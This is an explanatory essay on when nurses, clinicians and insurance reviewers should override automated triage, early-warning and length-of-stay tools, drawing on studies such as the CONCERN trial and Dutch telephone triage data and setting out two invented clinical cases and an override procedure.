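Some overrides have more to do with the service than with the patient. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* (Gottwald, de Bont and colleagues, 2026) mentions both nurses' instincts and busy schedules as reasons why Dutch telephone nurses change the software's urgency level. Nurses changed it in 7.8% of 22,089 consultations. Overriding did not significantly change how closely the urgency level matched the doctor's later decision to refer a child to hospital.

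### When worry is more than a hunch

Nurses sometimes worry about a patient before they can explain why. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that early warning systems often include this worry as a criterion for getting help when other signs look normal. The Royal College of Physicians in London, which publishes NEWS, advises staff to seek an urgent review whenever a patient's condition concerns them, whatever the score.

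Worry usually has a cause that someone can describe. A 2015 review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, traced it to 37 signs and symptoms, and found that nurses often reported worry before vital signs changed. For example, a patient may turn paler while needing slightly more oxygen, or his blood pressure may recover more slowly than before after a nurse turns him in bed. However, the studies in the review all looked back at past cases, so a nurse who knew that a patient had collapsed may have remembered more worry than she felt.

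Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided this problem by having nurses record their worry in advance. Nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever it changed. They did this for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) and identified 492 possible deteriorations. Reviewers who could not see the ratings confirmed 77% of these as real. They confirmed 68% of those identified by nurses with less than a year of experience and 79% of the rest.

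High ratings also predicted transfers to intensive care. On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed a transfer, compared with 2.6% of those rated 3 or 4 and 5.8% of those rated 4. A rating of 3 or 4 was about 18 times as common before a transfer as at other times (likelihood ratio 17.8).

This link may be partly self-fulfilling, because nurses called a doctor or other senior clinician in more than 90% of cases in which their worry rose to 2 or higher, and those calls could lead to transfers. But even when worry reached 4, the clinician came to examine the patient only 43% of the time.

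A likelihood ratio of 17.8 is high enough to justify many upgrades if the worry is based on information the tool lacks. Suppose a tool puts a patient's risk at 0.5% (an invented figure), and a nurse feels level 3 worry. Multiplying the odds by 17.8 raises the risk to about 8%, which is above the 4.8% threshold that applies when a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. But if she is worried mostly because of a fast pulse that the tool has already counted, her worry might multiply the odds by only five (also invented). The risk would then be about 2.5%, too low for an upgrade. A worried nurse should therefore try to work out what is worrying her and whether the tool has already counted it.

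A nurse's worry also cannot replace measuring vital signs. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites a Danish study done before hospitals in eastern Denmark adopted NEWS. One in five ward patients developed abnormal vital signs, and nurses were unaware of this in half of those patients.

### The CONCERN trial

A warning system called CONCERN estimates nurses' worry from how they monitor patients. A worried nurse tends to take more measurements and write more notes than hospital policy requires. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours. The system updates a green, yellow or red mark every hour on the list that the patient's nurses and doctors see when they log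 in, so a doctor can notice the nurse's concern even if nobody has called.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the system in 74 units of four US hospitals. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. A computer randomly chose half of the units to display the system's mark for a year, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

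In units with the mark, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients (NEJM Journal Watch). After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). The average stay was 6.6 days instead of 7.2. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely, as one would expect if staff acted earlier on signs of trouble.

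These results are impressive, but the death figures need careful reading because the researchers stopped following each patient at the first bad event. A patient who went to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer, not a death. This can't easily explain the whole difference in death rates. If the rates had been the same in both groups, the units with the mark would have had about 133 more deaths, but they had only about 58 more transfers than the other units' rate would predict.

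The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event occurred. If a red mark led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, more dying patients would have been excluded from the group with the mark. Twelve of the 37 units without the mark were intensive care units, compared with nine of the 37 with it. Unlike the adjusted figure, the raw death rates do not account for time in intensive care.

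The CONCERN trial supports the idea that nurses' concern contains useful information and that patients benefit when the whole team can see it. The trial did not test overrides, because nurses had no recommendation to accept or reject. The model also combined the behaviour of many nurses over many hours, so the trial does not show that one nurse's unease should overrule a low score.

Two studies suggest that this information adds to what conventional scores use. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the pager messages that staff at Vanderbilt University's hospital in Tennessee sent about patients. For predicting deterioration within 12 hours, the messages alone had an AUROC of 0.72, Epic's deterioration score had 0.77, and the two combined had 0.80.

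*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used records from intensive care units in 208 US hospitals. Among patients flagged by a standard vital-signs score, 12% went on to die or have a cardiac arrest, compared with 26% of those flagged by a model that also counted how often nurses recorded observations. The model also found slightly more of the patients at risk. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of adding the nurses' recording frequency, because the researchers fitted the model to their own records but used the vital-signs score with its usual fixed cutoff.

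### Why an upgrade needs less evidence than a downgrade

Because a missed emergency is usually much worse than a false alarm, a nurse can upgrade a patient on moderate evidence but should be nearly certain before she downgrades one. A service can build this into its rules by letting staff upgrade freely but requiring a second person to agree to a downgrade. The last step of the ESI already lets vital signs move a patient up from level 3 to level 2 but never down.

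No published study seems to have compared telephone services with and without such a rule. The nearest evidence comes from Dutch out-of-hours medical centres, where software suggests an urgency level and a nurse may raise or lower it, often after consulting the supervising doctor. At the centre described in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (2026), staff may depart from the recommendation only after consulting the doctor.

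Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, studied triage software used for callers with signs of a stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, studied the same software used for callers who were short of breath. Both teams found out later what had been wrong with each caller.

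| | Possible stroke | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | 1,269 | 1,833 |
| Recommendations overridden | 43% | 30% |
| Share of overrides that were upward | 67% | 41% |
| Serious cases rated urgent enough: software → final decision | 72% → 86% | 56% → 54% |
| Other callers given a low urgency: software → final decision | 48% → 40% | 61% → 65% |

For possible strokes, staff overrides gave about 97 more seriously ill callers an adequate urgency rating and caused about 46 more false alarms. That is a clear gain even if a false alarm is as bad as rating a seriously ill caller's case too low. This is also one of the few cases in which staff corrected a deployed triage tool and researchers could check the result against patients' diagnoses.

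For shortness of breath, most overrides lowered the urgency. They removed about 63 false alarms, but five additional serious cases were rated low urgency. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the added misses outweigh the false alarms removed. However, a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

The two results are consistent with the case for freer upgrades but don't prove it. The stroke calls date from 2014 to 2016 and the other calls from the pandemic. The nurses also got most of their information from the same phone call as the software, so strokes may simply be easier to recognise by ear, for example from slurred speech.

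### What happens when nobody may downgrade

Restricting downgrades can do harm if the tool is already very cautious. In England, staff without clinical training use software to triage urgent-care calls, and about half of the callers then speak to a clinician (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*). According to *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of 98,946 such calls and raised it for 12%. They downgraded 92% of the callers who were first told to get care within an hour. If clinicians could only raise the urgency, emergency services would have to see tens of thousands more people at short notice.

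A clinician should consider how cautious the automated triage already is before adding caution of her own. An organisation that sets a low threshold for treating cases as urgent has already allowed for the harm of missing an emergency. A nurse who upgrades a patient "to be safe", without any new information, allows for that harm twice.

A drawback of unrestricted discretion is that people use it very differently. In the English study, which clinician took the call was by far the strongest predictor of an urgent result. The odds of an urgent result were 55 times higher with a clinician near the top of the range than with one near the bottom. If the clinician near the bottom rated 10% of a group of callers as urgent, the one near the top would rate about 86% of similar callers as urgent.

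A Danish trial suggests that staff can lower a patient's score without causing more deaths, at least within a defined system. Eight hospitals compared the usual early warning score with a version that included the nurse's clinical assessment. According to its listing on Veeva, the trial aimed to avoid unnecessary observations without raising mortality. Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022) found in *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* that deaths within 30 days were no higher than with the usual score, within the margin they had set beforehand. They advised caution with surgical patients.

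### Who waits when someone else moves up

If one doctor spends 15 minutes on each patient, upgrading four patients adds an hour to the wait of everyone they overtake, and one of those people may have an illness nobody has recognised yet.

Upgrades may also go to the wrong people. Basu reports that nurses in northern California undertriaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients. Nurses also appear more willing to rate white patients as more urgent than a rule-based score does, so a rule that makes upgrades easier could widen this gap. It may also favor patients who are articulate or have a relative to argue for them.

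This objection supports asking for a reason for upgrades too, but not requiring a supervisor's approval, which would delay the patients who most need quick care. The reasons would help a hospital explain any difference in how often nurses upgrade patients from different groups. Nobody appears to have tested whether asking for a reason makes upgrades fairer.

### A heart drug that hides a fast pulse

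In an invented case, a 71-year-old man comes to an emergency department feeling dizzy. His pulse is 84 and his blood pressure is 106/64. The triage tool uses his age, complaint, vital signs and current medical problems, but not his medicines. It estimates his chance of needing critical care at 1.5%, below its 5% threshold for level 2, so it recommends level 3.

The nurse has already noticed that he looks pale. She asks what he takes, and he shows her a box of metoprolol, a beta blocker, which slows the heart. Internal bleeding normally raises the pulse, but metoprolol can keep it below 100, so both the tool and the ESI's own check on vital signs can miss a bleed. His record shows that his blood pressure is usually about 150, so 106 is low for him.

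These facts need to be only a little over three times as common among patients who need critical care as among those who don't to raise his risk from 1.5% to the 4.8% threshold. A blood pressure that is low for this patient, together with an unreliable pulse reading, could plausibly be enough. The nurse assigns level 2 and writes: "Takes metoprolol, so normal pulse unreliable; blood pressure well below usual."

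A clinician who disagrees with the tool should not enter a false pulse of 115 to make it recommend level 2. The next doctor would read the number as a real measurement, and the hospital would have no record of the tool's error, which it could otherwise fix.

If the department is so crowded that the threshold rises to 17%, the same facts would have to be about 13 times as common among patients who need critical care as among those who don't to justify moving him up. She may not be sure that they are. She can still ask for a quick blood test, check his blood pressure again in ten minutes, or ask a doctor to look at him briefly. These steps disrupt the department much less than putting him ahead of everyone at level 3, and any of them could settle the question.

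The case for overriding the tool would be weaker if it already used the patient's list of medicines, because the model might have learned how beta blockers affect the pulse. The nurse needs to know which inputs the tool uses, and a hospital could print these on a card at the triage desk. Nurses also miss such patients. Basu notes that patients on high-risk medicines were undertriaged 30% more often in the northern California study.

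### A forecast that ends payment as an infection appears

In a second invented case, a 78-year-old woman enters a nursing facility after a hip operation. On the first day, a model forecasts a stay of 17 days, and the insurer plans to stop paying after that. On day 16, a nurse finds that the woman's wound is red and leaking pus and her temperature is 38.4°C. A doctor starts antibiotics through a drip. Her physiotherapist notes that she can no longer manage the six steps to her front door.

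The forecast may have been reasonable on day one, but it didn't account for the infection, which is now the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg. A claims reviewer who sees only the forecast and last week's progress notes will find nothing wrong with ending payment, so the facility has to send the new notes and the reviewer has to read them.

The infection justifies an extension because it changes the care she needs. She now needs a drip every day, and she can't get into her house. If the wound were only slightly red and she could take tablets at home, the model still wouldn't have accounted for the infection, but that might not be a reason to keep her in the facility.

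Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the patient needs another week. If leaving too early is four times as bad as paying for an unnecessary week, any chance above 20% justifies extending the stay. The reviewer can extend payment for four days instead of approving an open-ended stay, and ask for a new assessment on the third day, when the doctor should know whether the antibiotics are working.

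The Medicare Advantage guidance on predicted stays also requires a reassessment before coverage ends. But a reviewer with a target like the one UnitedHealth managers reportedly set would miss that target if she granted the extension. She needs to be able to record the infection as the reason for the extension and have the case removed from her figures.

A patient may instead recover faster than forecast. If the reviewer then wants to stop payment on day 12, she is making a downward override, and someone who has examined the patient should agree first.

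### A procedure for overriding

If there is time, a clinician should form an opinion before seeing the recommendation, though the evidence for this is mixed. Answering first made physicians in the skin-image experiment defer less but did not make them more accurate, and doctors in the MARS-ED trial almost never revised the plans they had already made. Judging first is therefore most useful if the person then has to explain any disagreement with the recommendation instead of just keeping the original answer. A claims reviewer can do the same by reading the treating doctor's notes before the software's summary.

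The person should then name the fact that justifies the override in a few words. This advice is based on argument rather than testing, but naming a fact separates a specific reason from a general feeling and gives colleagues something to check. Wan and colleagues note that nurses find it hard to justify their concern when vital signs are normal or a model's threshold has not been reached, so a form that requires a measurement would block some good overrides. "Worried: confused since this morning, according to his daughter" should be enough for an upgrade. Such facts often come from patients and relatives. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical wards, found that when nurses worried about patients who later had complications, a common reason was that the patients themselves reported feeling worse.

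A second person should review any downgrade, ideally without seeing the first person's reasons. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (2026) describes a US nurse phone line that consulted emergency physicians by telephone. In 15,196 calls, the physicians agreed with the software's urgency rating in 56%, lowered it in 34% and raised it in 10%. The second opinion allowed many downgrades and also caught some callers whom the software had ranked too low.

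However, a doctor's opinion is not always the safer one. In Denmark, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* compared nurses who used decision software with family doctors answering similar calls. A panel of physicians who listened to the recordings judged that the doctors had undertriaged 7.3% of callers and the nurses 3.7%, although the nurses overtriaged more. The second person should therefore form an opinion before seeing the tool's recommendation, but should not replace the recommendation with a quick impression.

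Staff also need to log what they decided and what happened to the patient. Nurses using the Dutch software are supposed to record a reason for each override, but they can finish a call without doing so. In about 20% of the stroke calls, researchers listening to the recording could tell that the nurse had overridden the software but not which urgency level she had chosen. In one example, the nurse told the caller that an ambulance was on its way while the system still listed the call as needing care within three hours. Three experienced doctors had to work out the real urgency of these calls afterwards.

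An audit should cover followed recommendations as well as overrides, and it needs plenty of both. With 100 overrides, chance can shift the measured difference between the staff's accuracy and the tool's by about 20 percentage points in either direction. With a single nurse's dozen overrides, the shift can exceed 50 points, so a manager should not use those overrides to rank her. Grouping overrides by reason is more useful. A hospital might learn that nurses who override the tool are usually right when they cite a medicine and usually wrong when they cite a patient's manner.

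If the same reason for overriding the tool keeps proving right, the hospital can add it to the tool's inputs. This is already happening with staff concern. The children's hospital in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* (2026) has staff rate their concern about a patient from 0 to 3. If a hospital feeds such a rating into its model, it has to tell the nurses, because a nurse who then overrides the model because of the same concern would be counting it twice.
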